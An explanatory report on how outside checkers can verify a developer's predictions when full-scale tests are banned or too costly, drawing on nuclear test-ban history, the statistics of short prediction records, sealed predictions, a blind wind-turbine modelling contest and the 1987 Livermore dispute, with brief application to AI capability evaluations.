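# Verifying a developer's predictions when full-scale testing is banned or too costly

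## What is being checked, and what the treaties forbid

Some systems are never tested in full under the conditions that matter, because the test would be illegal, harmful or too expensive. The developer of such a system may still claim to know how a full test would turn out. An outside checker, such as a review panel, a regulator or sometimes a rival state, then has to work out what other evidence would justify believing that claim. Most of the experience with this problem comes from nuclear weapons. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of it.

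The standard case is the American nuclear warhead. At the height of the Cold War the United States held more than 30,000 warheads and exploded about one a week in the Nevada desert. It has exploded none since 1992. Its weapons laboratories still certify that the warheads would work, and the president, Congress and the armed forces have to decide whether to believe them. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, describe the old tests as final exams for both the warheads and their designers. The laboratories replaced the tests with supercomputers, experiments on parts of a warhead and closer inspection of ageing warheads, at a planned $4 billion to $5 billion a year, roughly what the testing programme had cost. Reis chaired the group that drew up the plan, so the paper is partly an account of his own work.

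Not everyone accepted the exchange. When the Senate debated a permanent test ban in October 1999, the former officials Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch wrote that the scientific case for doing without tests over the long term "simply has not been made". They objected that the new programme was too young for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing, but they did not predict that any warhead would fail. Reis and colleagues grant that the doubt was arguably fair in 1999 and think it has since been answered, though no explosive test has settled the question.

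A modern warhead has two stages. The first, the primary, implodes a piece of fissile metal, usually plutonium, and releases a burst of x-rays. A casing traps the x-rays, and their energy sets off the second stage. If the primary is too weak, the second stage does not go off as designed, and the yield (the energy of the explosion, in kilotons of TNT) falls far short. Certifying an old warhead therefore depends largely on whether its primary will still be strong enough. The laboratories judge this by comparing the margin above failure with their uncertainty.

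Age makes that harder to know. When the programme began, barely fifty years had passed since anyone first made plutonium metal. Many experts expected helium bubbles to merge into voids and weaken the metal. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most plutonium cores would last 85 years or more, and by 2016 nobody had seen bubbles merge this way. But the laboratories still lacked complete data on old plutonium under the conditions of a weapon's implosion.

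### Three claims that sound alike

A developer who says "we can predict the test" may mean several things, and the evidence for one can be useless for another.

The narrowest claim is a prediction of a single test's result. For example, a laboratory predicts that a device will yield 100 kilotons, and instruments measure 104 in the test. That settles the claim, but one accurate prediction could be luck, and it is little evidence of how the next device will perform.

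A broader claim is that the developer's method usually gives predictions within Y percent of the measured result. Only a set of comparisons between predictions and test results can support this claim, and those tests have to resemble the case at hand. A laboratory that has predicted the results of fifty tests of one familiar design has shown rather little about how well it can predict an unfamiliar one.

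A laboratory may also claim that its stated uncertainty is right. It attaches a range to each prediction and says how often such ranges will contain the measured result. Suppose it makes ten predictions and every result lands within 15 percent. The claim "usually within 20 percent" would easily hold. But suppose the laboratory had also given each prediction a range of plus or minus 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and only four of the ten results fell inside. Its predictions would be good, but far less accurate than it claimed. A second laboratory might give ranges running from a third of its prediction to three times it. All ten results would fall inside, but the ranges would be too wide to help anyone determine whether a primary clears a threshold.

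For a safety or reliability decision, the uncertainty claim often matters most, because the decision depends on the bad case rather than the typical one. It is also the easiest to get wrong without noticing. At the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at the Livermore laboratory that forms part of the warhead programme, scientists could check their predictions by running the real experiment. At the planning stage, the best computer codes suggested that the laser could ignite a capsule of fusion fuel. Despite considerable effort, it had not done so by 2016, and the first ignition came in December 2022. Reis and colleagues attributed much of the trouble to asymmetries and small flaws whose effect the designers had underestimated. A plastic support membrane 110 nanometres thick could substantially disturb an implosion. An uncertainty range that omits such effects is too narrow, and more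 computing of the same kind will not widen it.

Under a test ban, nobody can check the first claim directly for a warhead. The checker has to rely on the method's record, on the ranges having been stated honestly, and on an argument that the untested case is close enough to tested ones. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that under a ban, a state can deploy with confidence only designs that fall within the range of those it has already tested. France planned for this limit by validating what it called a "robust warhead" concept in its last series of explosions, in 1995. It then designed its later warheads to that concept because it would not be able to prove them by testing.

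### Predicting a test and obeying a treaty

Checking whether a developer can predict a test's result is different from checking whether a state is keeping its promise not to test. People confuse the two because both involve the same laboratories and test sites. Checking a prediction concerns an explosion that has not happened, while checking compliance means working out whether a test has taken place, for example whether a tremor came from an earthquake, a mine blast or a bomb.

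The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) describes the steps in checking compliance. Analysts detect signals at separate sensors, group those that seem to share a source, estimate where and when the event took place, identify what it was, and attribute it to a country if it was a nuclear explosion. An international data centre in Vienna helps with expert advice, but each state decides for itself what the event was and which country was responsible. None of these steps checks whether a country's warheads work.

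The two kinds of checking overlap. A state that has promised to keep its explosions below a certain yield must predict each device's yield before firing it, so a wrong prediction can break the promise. Under a total ban, the legal experiments that support predictions can look to outsiders like illegal ones. China, Russia and the United States all run weapons-related experiments at their former test sites, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the ban, warns that others might mistake this work for explosions. The ban itself also depends on confidence in predictions. When President Clinton sent the 1996 treaty to the Senate, he said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if his secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a weapon type critical to the deterrent.

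### The test limits from 1963 to 1996

Until 1963 states could test nuclear weapons of any size wherever they liked. The biggest American explosion, in 1954, yielded 15,000 kilotons, and the biggest Soviet one, in 1961, yielded about 50,000. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. It set up no international monitoring. Each nuclear state watched the others with its own sensors, satellites and intelligence.

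The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), the two countries ratified it only on 11 December 1990, after joint experiments in which each side's experts assessed the other's method of measuring yields. A side understanding allowed for slight accidental breaches. The treaty ruled out full-yield tests of warheads designed to exceed 150 kilotons, so their developers had to infer full-yield performance from smaller explosions long before testing stopped altogether.

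The American moratorium on nuclear testing is national policy, not a treaty obligation. It dates from 1992, when Congress passed and President George H. W. Bush signed a law halting tests for nine months. President Clinton extended it in July 1993 and told the Department of Energy to remain able to resume testing.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) is the broadest of the test bans. Its first article, as printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not define an explosion in technical terms, but the five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises agreed during the negotiations that the ban covers any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Computer modelling, laser fusion, research on materials and "subcritical"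 experiments remain legal. Subcritical experiments drive plutonium with explosives but use too little of it to sustain a chain reaction.

The CTBT has not entered into force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga brought the total number of ratifications to 179 in the summer of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The monitoring stations already operate provisionally, but nobody can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

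### Threats to resume testing, 2025–2026

At the end of October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He cited other countries' testing programmes, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) points out that the latest certification of the stockpile had come only a few weeks earlier, so doubt about the warheads does not seem to have been the reason.

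Officials then explained it in ways that are hard to reconcile, and the Hoover Institution has collected several of their statements. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said three days later that "these are not nuclear explosions". In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the president had meant Russian and Chinese tests that did produce a nuclear yield. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reports that DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests.

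DiNanno also accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, hiding it by "decoupling", a technique for weakening the seismic signal, and preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China's ambassador called this "completely unfounded" and a pretext for American testing, according to the news station WTOP. US officials have since put the 2020 event at 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That is one fifteen-thousandth of the 1974 limit. The National Academy judged in 2002 that a state could not confidently hide an explosion above 1 or 2 kilotons, which is at least a hundred times larger. Data from the treaty's own network and from civilian seismic stations are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), which is unsurprising for an event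 that small.

The United States also accuses Russia of very small forbidden tests, which Russia denies. Russia's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the country still keeps the moratorium the Soviet Union began in 1990 but would have to respond if the United States or another signatory tested (*Amenaza directa a la moratoria*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). In *Trump's call to resume nuclear testing after decades revives a Cold War debate*, experts told The New York Times they thought Russia and China could explode a device fairly quickly, while the United States had made few serious preparations.

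As of early December 2026, no country has openly set off a nuclear explosion since North Korea did in 2017. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they laid out no steps towards limits. American and Chinese officials have talked quietly about the 2020 allegation. The moratorium holds for now, but it depends on each country's choice because the treaty behind it is not in force.

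### Why a full AI test may be unavailable

No treaty stands in the way of testing an AI model. The obstacles are of other kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the full test would itself be harmful or illegal. To test fully whether a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, an evaluator would have to let an untrained person try to make one with the model's help. The evaluator has to use a harmless task instead and argue that success on it correlates with success on the dangerous one. Other tests are lawful but too expensive. For example, a task might take an expert several months, and the evaluator would have to run it enough times to measure a success rate and pay experts to do it for comparison.

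A company may also want to predict what its next model will and will not be able to do before it spends the money on training. These predictions are easier to check than those about nuclear warheads, because evaluators can measure many of the predicted abilities once training ends, while a permanent test ban rules out ever testing a warhead at full scale. If the company wrote its forecast down beforehand, the public can see whether it was right.

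### Who does the checking

How much an outside checker can establish depends mostly on what it may see.

A cleared domestic panel has the most access. Its members hold security clearances or, in a company's case, have signed confidentiality agreements, and they can read the designs, old test records and computer codes. They can also ask for a calculation to be rerun with different assumptions, so they can directly examine a method's track record and stated uncertainties. However, everyone else has to take the panel's word, and few people have the necessary expertise without having worked for or alongside the developer.

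Unlike a panel, a regulator can usually withhold approval or demand documents from the developer. But it can assess only what the law entitles it to see and its staff can understand, and the developer normally prepares the evidence. The Senate was in a similar position in 1999. It could reject the treaty, and did, but it depended on witnesses and advisers for the physics, and they disagreed.

A rival state has neither the documents nor the power. It relies on what it can detect from outside, such as seismic waves, radioactive traces and satellite pictures, and on whatever the developer agrees to show. Even skilled observers miss things from that distance. After the Soviet Union broke up and its region's seismic archives opened, analysts found 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan that Western seismologists had not recognised, most of them below one kiloton. Closer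 access is possible but slow to arrange. American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. Its source credited the idea to the Chinese side, but senior Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that they had proposed it.

The rival also needs a different standard of proof. A panel advising a president wants strong grounds for thinking that the warheads will work. To be deterred from attacking, the rival only has to think it likely enough that most of them would work, and a laboratory's published research and visible competence may do much to persuade it. The published research helps very little if the rival wants to be sure that the laboratory is not secretly testing.

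## How much a short record of predictions can prove

The most direct evidence that a developer can predict its test results is a record of its past predictions beside the measured results. This record is usually short. An outside checker can work out how much a record of a given length proves, and it often proves less than people expect.

### Bias and scatter

Percentages are an awkward way to state errors. A result at twice the prediction is 100 percent too high, while a result at half the prediction is only 50 percent too low, though the developer was wrong by a factor of two both times. Logarithms remove the asymmetry. The error of one prediction is then

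error = ln(measured result ÷ predicted result)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A result at twice the prediction gives +0.69, a result at half gives −0.69, and a perfect prediction gives zero. Small errors come out close to the ordinary percentage. A laboratory that predicts 100 kilotons and measures 104 has an error of 0.039, or about 4 percent.

Bias is the average error over the whole record, a consistent tendency to predict too high or too low. Scatter is the spread of the errors around that average, measured by the standard deviation. Suppose a laboratory has ten results on record, with an average error of −0.105 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its devices have yielded on average about 10 percent less than it predicted, and single results typically differ from that average by about 10 percent in either direction.

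The laboratory can correct the bias by multiplying its next prediction by 0.9, but it cannot correct the scatter because it does not know whether the next result will fall above or below the corrected prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. With the bias removed, a scatter of 0.10 therefore gives an uncertainty factor of exp(1.96 × 0.10), or 1.22, meaning that 95 percent of predictions fall within a factor of 1.22 of the true value. Some of the scatter may come from errors in the instruments that measure the result.

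Ten results give only rough estimates of the bias and the scatter. In this example, the true bias could be from 3 to 16 percent low, at 95 percent confidence. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019), a paper on the safety of an American test reactor, gives the standard formula for the scatter. If the errors follow a bell curve, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of results, s the observed scatter and σ the true scatter. With ten results and an observed scatter of 0.10, the true scatter could lie between about 0.07 and 0.18, which means an uncertainty factor between 1.14 and 1.43. For a device with a predicted yield of 150 kilotons, a factor of 1.14 gives a range of roughly 130 to 170 kilotons, and a factor of 1.43 gives roughly 105 to 215. The reactor engineers, by contrast,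 could run their computer model 1,200 times, which fixes the scatter of its output to within about 3 percent.

### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of results that fall inside the ranges a developer stated, and very wide ranges will always make it high.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses an artificial example to show that a forecaster's ranges can be reliable but uninformative. Each day a computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which stands for the current state of the weather. It then draws the day's result from a second bell curve, centred on that number and also with standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster knows the day's number and centres the forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the number and issues the same forecast every day, based on the long-run distribution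 of results. Over time, 95 percent of results fall inside each forecaster's 95 percent ranges. But the climatological forecaster's ranges are about 40 percent wider, and because they are the same every day, they are no help in predicting how tomorrow will differ from any other day. A weapons laboratory would be doing much the same if it gave every new device a range covering the yields of all its old ones.

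Their simulation includes a forecaster who should worry a checker more. He gives each day's forecast to one of three students, chosen at random. One student always centres the forecast half a unit too high, another centres it half a unit too low, and the third states too wide a range. Over 10,000 simulated days, the pooled record looks almost perfectly calibrated, although every forecast was wrong. A laboratory that was too optimistic about its new designs and too pessimistic about its old ones could produce a similar record. The checker can look for this by splitting the record by type of device, but with only ten tests, each group would be very small.

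A scoring rule can combine coverage and width in a single number. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain the interval score, which they recommended for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. The score is the width of the stated range, plus a penalty if the result falls outside it, so lower scores are better. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range, where α is the share of results that should fall outside. For a 95 percent range, α is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 times that distance.

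Imagine three laboratories that each predict 100 kilotons for the same ten devices. Four of the devices yield 100 kilotons and six yield 110. The first laboratory gave a range of 95 to 105. Its width costs 10 points each time, and six misses of 5 kilotons cost 200 points apiece, so its average score is 130. The second gave a range of 33 to 300, never missed, and scores 267. The third gave 80 to 120 and scores 40. (When devices differ greatly in size, it is better to score the logarithms of the yields, or the largest devices will dominate the average.)

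The interval score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a laboratory raises the top of its range by one kiloton, the extra width adds one penalty point, but the factor 2/α means that the change removes 40 penalty points if the result lands above the new top. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the laboratory believes the chance of such a result is more than one in 40. It does best to put the top of its range where it expects 2.5 percent of results to lie above, and the bottom where it expects 2.5 percent to lie below.

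Some sensible-looking scoring rules lack this property. Until its 2018/2019 season, the American government's flu-forecasting contest used a score that gave credit for near misses. This score was easier to interpret, but Bracher and colleagues point out that it was not proper, so forecasters could sometimes gain by reporting something other than their beliefs. They also accept that a harsher rule than the interval score may be right where a single bad forecast would do great harm. A checker who needs a harsher rule should choose it before seeing any results.

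### A record with no misses

A developer's record may contain no misses. If each of its predicted ranges has an independent probability p of missing the result, the chance of n tests without a miss is (1 − p)^n. If p were 50 percent, ten tests without a miss would happen about once in a thousand tries, so a checker could safely rule out a miss rate that high. If p were 10 percent, the same record would occur 35 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out that rate.

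By convention the dividing line is 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that the record does not rule out:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A developer with ten predictions and no misses may still produce ranges that miss a quarter of the time. If the predictions are independent, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the miss rate for that record is 26 percent.

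| Tests with no miss | Miss rate still possible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 95 percent confidence level means that a developer with a true miss rate above 26 percent would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the true miss rate is below 26 percent.

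Getting the bound down to 5 percent takes 59 tests. Reactor engineers know this number as how many times they must run a computer model for the worst output to bound 95 percent of all outputs with 95 percent confidence. According to Hallee, discarding one extreme result raises the requirement to 93 runs, and discarding two raises it to 124. The same numbers apply to a prediction record with one or two misses. But model runs only bound what the model will calculate, so they don't count as comparisons with reality.

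Even when nuclear testing was legal and frequent, a single warhead design was usually tested far fewer than 59 times. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing*, written in 1987 by Miller, Brown and Alonso, three senior staff at the Livermore laboratory, states that a nuclear weapon was "usually nuclear tested fewer than ten times during its 20-year lifetime". At that rate, 59 tests of one design would have taken more than a century. The number of tests on a single design was therefore too small to show that predictions for it missed less than one time in twenty. The laboratories had to get the rest of their confidence from physics and from their experience with other designs.

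It is reasonable to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of trials alone, but a developer may fairly object that this ignores everything else known. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior knowledge can matter. In their example, doctors give a new x-ray contrast agent to 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. The usual shortcut, 3 divided by the number of patients, gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the risk. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. An analyst who starts from that figure, and thinks it 95 percent likely that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 percent, gets an upper limit of 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the first.

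Most of that improvement comes from the assumption that the new agent is like the old one. Likewise, a laboratory may be right when it uses its knowledge of physics to lower the upper limit on its miss rate from 26 percent to 2 percent, but the checker has to examine the physics, because the ten tests did not establish the lower figure. There is also no neutral starting point. After ten trials without a miss, several textbook ways of representing complete ignorance give upper limits from almost zero to 24 percent.

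Assuming the highest possible rate is not always cautious either. The question interested Winkler and colleagues because Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The shortcut put the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023 percent. At that rate, and with a disease found in one baby in 250,000, she had a 1.8 percent chance of being ill. The researchers' best estimate of the false-positive rate was lower, which raised the chance to 5.3 percent, so the "conservative" figure had made the danger look smaller. Similarly, an American panel may want to assume the worst about how often its warheads fall short, but a rival state that assumed the same could underrate the weapons aimed at it.

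### When the next case is different

The bound applies only to cases like those already on the record. Suppose a developer has made 59 predictions about familiar designs, all correct, and a fifth of its future predictions will concern a new kind of device. The record limits the miss rate to 5 percent for predictions about familiar designs but sets no limit for the new device. The overall miss rate could therefore be as high as 24 percent, which is little better than the bound from ten correct predictions.

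The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and predictions from one laboratory rarely are. Ten of them may rest on the same computer code and measurements of plutonium. If the code leaves out an effect that was negligible in all ten devices, all ten predictions will be right, and no one could tell from them that the code will be wrong about an eleventh device in which the effect is large.

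Miller and two colleagues described a version of this at Livermore. The laboratory usually predicted the first test of a new device well, and they argued that this was not evidence, as some people thought, that the weapons in the stockpile were reliable. A first test generally used established technology with generous margins, so its result was easy to predict. Margins shrank later, when designers fitted the device to a particular missile, added safety features or tried it at extreme temperatures, and yields sometimes fell short. Their reasoning is sound, although they had an interest in the conclusion because they were arguing against tighter test limits and their own laboratory did the testing.

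To show that the next case is close enough to the tested ones, someone has to list what has changed, such as the materials, dimensions or temperature, and give physical reasons why the changes do not matter. More statistics will not settle this. If several things have changed together, checking that each is within its tested range is not enough, because the combination may be new.

### Sealing a prediction

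All of this takes for granted that the developer made its predictions before it knew the results. A hindcast is weaker evidence, because the developer can adjust the code until it agrees with the known answer. Given enough adjustable numbers, a code can match ten past tests and still be useless for the eleventh. Only a blind prediction rules this out. The developer may not want to reveal its prediction in advance, but it can still prove afterwards that it did not change it:

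1. The developer and the checker agree in writing on the quantity to predict, the instrument that will measure it, the tolerance or scoring rule, and what would make the test void.
2. The developer writes its prediction and range in a file, along with the version of the code and the inputs, and adds a long random number.
3. It runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and deposits the string with the checker. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find a different file that gives the same string.
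4. The test goes ahead and the checker records the instrument's reading.
5. The developer hands over the file. The checker hashes it again, confirms that the string matches, and scores the prediction.

The random number stops the checker from guessing the predicted yield. Without it, an ordinary laptop could hash a file for every possible yield almost at once, since there are only about 1,500 between 1 and 150 kilotons in steps of 0.1. An AI company could use the same procedure to seal a forecast of a model's test score before training it.

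A dishonest developer can still defeat the procedure by sealing many predictions and opening only the one that turns out right. With a tolerance of 10 percent either way, fourteen predictions are enough to cover every yield from 10 to 150 kilotons. The developer could also seal one honest prediction for each of ten tests and open only the accurate ones. The checker can prevent both by keeping a single register that allows one sealed prediction per test and sets a date by which the developer must open it. A prediction still sealed after that date counts as a miss, and the developer gets no credit for predictions outside the register.

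The hash function must also be secure. In November 2007, in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections using a Sony PlayStation 3*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a hash of a document that they said named the next president. They had used MD5, a widely known function for which they could prepare different documents with the same hash, so they could wait for the election and then reveal the document that named the winner. De Weger warned in *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president* (2007) that the same method worked on any two executable files. A developer using MD5 could therefore register one hash and later reveal whichever of several prepared predictions had come true. Newer functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

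Arms-control researchers have proposed similar seals for treaty declarations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a scheme in which a state such as North Korea would commit itself to a full declaration of its nuclear sites at the start and reveal the sensitive parts in stages as negotiations advanced. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adds a random draw, in which a state that had promised to limit its missiles would use a public random number generator to choose which silos to display to satellites as empty.

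A draw like that would also suit a laboratory that must keep some of its predictions secret. It could seal a hundred predictions and open ten that it had no part in choosing. If the ten included no misses, the checker could conclude that at most about a quarter of the hundred were misses.

A seal proves that a file existed on a certain date, but not what the developer knew at the time. A laboratory that had secretly run a similar test, or that could adjust the device after sealing its prediction, would pass every step.

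### A blind contest with a wind turbine

In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) held a public blind prediction contest. It had tested a turbine with a 10-metre rotor in the 24-by-37-metre wind tunnel at NASA's Ames centre, recording its behaviour under more than 1,700 conditions. It then invited modellers from around the world to predict a small selection of the results. The contest needed no cryptography because NREL already had the measurements and withheld them from the contestants. In September 2000 NREL instructed contestants to work only from the properties of the turbine and the conditions in the tunnel.

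Thirty experts from 18 organisations took part, using 19 modelling tools on up to 20 cases. Simms, Schreck and colleagues (2001), in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel*, reported how far apart they were:

| Condition | Predicted power, as a share of measured | Predicted bending force on the blade, as a share of measured |
|---|---|---|
| Steady wind from straight ahead, no stall | 25–175% | 85–150% |
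| Higher wind speeds, blades in stall | 30–275% | 60–125% |

In stall, air stops flowing smoothly over the blade. Simms and colleagues called the predictions for stall especially disappointing, but the scatter in the first row troubled them more because those conditions were supposed to be easy to predict. The highest power prediction was seven times the lowest in the easy conditions and nine times the lowest in stall. Logarithmic errors in the easy conditions ranged from −0.56 to +1.39.

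Instrument error does not explain the modellers' poor predictions. NREL and NASA measured the air pressure with separate systems, and on average the two differed by less than 0.22 percent of full scale. The measured values often lay near the average of all the predictions, so the modellers as a group often had little bias. But their individual predictions varied enormously, and low bias across the group does not help a buyer who has to rely on one modeller.

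Much of the scatter came from the modellers as well as the software. They all received the same description of the turbine, including several sets of wind-tunnel data on the shape of its blades, but each had to decide which data to use and how to adapt them to a rotating blade. NREL left these choices open because modellers face them in ordinary work. The contest therefore tested each tool together with its user, and a good result might not hold for another user of the same tool.

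Some of the good results were also partly luck. A few modellers overestimated the force on one part of the blade and underestimated it on another, so the errors cancelled out in the total. A checker who had sealed only the predictions of total power would have recorded a success. Also sealing predictions of the forces at several points along the blade would have exposed the mistake without any more tests.

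One tool stood out by predicting the forces along the blade consistently well, even in deep stall. It solved the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions, but it needed days of computer time for each case and could handle only the simplest cases, with the wind from straight ahead. Its modeller told Simms and colleagues that he had had poor results with some other blade shapes, so anyone judging the tool by this contest alone would have overrated it.

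NREL published the predictions without names to spare the contestants embarrassment. That probably helped to attract thirty experts, but outsiders could judge only the field as a whole, not any particular developer. NREL also planned a second phase in which modellers would see the measurements and adjust their tools. Simms and colleagues expected this to improve accuracy for a limited set of turbines and conditions. Agreement with the same tunnel data after such tuning would be a hindcast, and only another blind test, on a different turbine, would show how much of the improvement was real.

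## The record of past nuclear tests and the 1987 Livermore dispute

The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, according to the National Academies. Designers predicted how each device would perform and then measured the results, so the test archive is also a record of how well they predict. The full record is far longer than that for any single warhead, but most of it is secret. Its value as evidence became a subject of public dispute in October 1987, when the Livermore laboratory issued two reports with opposite conclusions.

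### Why Livermore wrote two reports

Tighter limits on nuclear tests were under debate in 1987. *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Owens, 1987) described a bill in Congress that would have denied money for any test above 1 kiloton. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987), part of a debate in the journal *Science*, proposed a 1-kiloton limit with an exception for an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons, to check that the stockpile still worked. In the same debate, George Miller and Paul Brown of Livermore and a co-author argued against lowering the 150-kiloton limit.

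The dispute was about how much the laboratories needed nuclear explosions to keep old warheads reliable. On 30 March 1987, five members of the House and Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, asking him to let one of his physicists, Ray Kidder, study two questions. The first was whether past faults in warheads proved that the laboratories needed nuclear tests to find or correct such faults. The second was whether it would be enough to inspect warheads, test them without nuclear explosions, and rebuild them to the old design when they wore out.

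Batzel agreed and added that Miller, his associate director for defence systems, would write a separate report on the same questions. Marsh (1993), in *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the US Navy, wrote more bluntly that the laboratory would make Kidder available only if it could submit a second report.

The lawmakers picked one expert and the laboratory picked the others. Kidder had already taken a side early in 1987, when he wrote *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a rebuttal of J. W. Rosengren, who had published a report on the subject in 1983. None of this discredits either report, but it is a reason to check each side's choice of tests.

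### Kidder's case

*Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1987) drew on three groups of tests: the stockpile confidence tests of 1979 to 1986, in which the laboratories exploded warheads of types already in service; all tests above 1 kiloton from 1980 to 1984; and the first tests of new primaries from 1977 to 1986. The public version is an abridgement of a classified study, with marks where the censors removed text.

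Kidder concluded from this record that a high degree of confidence in the existing warheads was justified. He also thought they were robust enough for the laboratories to rebuild them and trust the copies without a nuclear test. This second conclusion requires more than good predictions, because a rebuilt warhead always differs slightly from the original and the design has to tolerate small differences that nobody planned or noticed.

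Marsh later called the record of predicting primary yields "remarkably good" and argued that it could not have been so good if American warheads were sensitive to the small variations in materials and workmanship that every production line introduces. He thought the new primaries illustrated this especially well because they had performed excellently in their first tests. Outsiders cannot check his assessment because the government classified his entire chapter on predictive ability.

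If a device were sensitive to tiny unrecorded differences, its measured yields would scatter around the predictions even if the computer code were perfect. Small scatter therefore suggests that the design tolerates such differences, but only the kinds that occurred in the tested devices. A factory that reopens after twenty years with new suppliers and staff may introduce others.

### Livermore's reply

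Miller, Brown and Alonso granted that first-test predictions usually succeeded but gave that success little weight because margins shrank later. They reported that a third of all warhead designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve a problem, and that nuclear testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases.

Their detailed list allows a closer count. Livermore had designed 16 of the warheads and its rival Los Alamos 25, and 15 of these 41 designs appear on the list, or 37 percent. The experts had considered nearly all of them adequately tested and reliable. The report also describes several tests that gave less than the designers expected:

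| Warhead | What had changed | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|
| W52, army missile | A safer explosive, adopted while testing was halted | A fraction of the prediction |
| W45, navy and army weapons | Age | Half the prediction |
| B43, bomb | Age | Half the prediction |
| Unnamed, early 1980s | Environmental conditions, and perhaps the grain size of the explosive | Primary 25 percent low |
| W68, submarine missile | A new explosive and other new materials | Low, no figure given |
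| W84, cruise missile | Small production changes and simulated ageing | Low, no figure given |

Another cruise-missile warhead, the W80, failed a test at low temperature just as it was ready for deployment.

These errors are too large to be ordinary scatter. For a laboratory whose errors had a scatter of 0.10, a result at half the prediction would lie about seven standard deviations out, which should practically never happen on a bell curve. Either the designers' calculations left out something that mattered, or the device differed from the one they had calculated.

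### The W68 and the W84

The W68 and W84 were the most troubling cases because they were recent, and because in 1987 nobody could explain them.

The W68 warhead armed the Poseidon submarine missile. Routine inspections showed that its explosive was decomposing and that the decomposition products were damaging the detonators, so Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive. The designers had tested a version of the W68 with that explosive during its original development. They expected little trouble but fired a rebuilt warhead under simulated extreme conditions, and the yield fell further than the earlier test had led them to expect.

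Besides changing the explosive, the builders had to replace certain materials because some suppliers had gone out of business. No one had thought these substitutions important. The new explosive may also have differed subtly from the batch in the earlier test. Miller and colleagues could not tell which change, or combination of changes, was to blame. They thought that even a fresh batch of the old explosive might have produced the same result. Storing the original materials would not have solved the problem, because the ingredients of one of them changed significantly after only two years, even under refrigeration.

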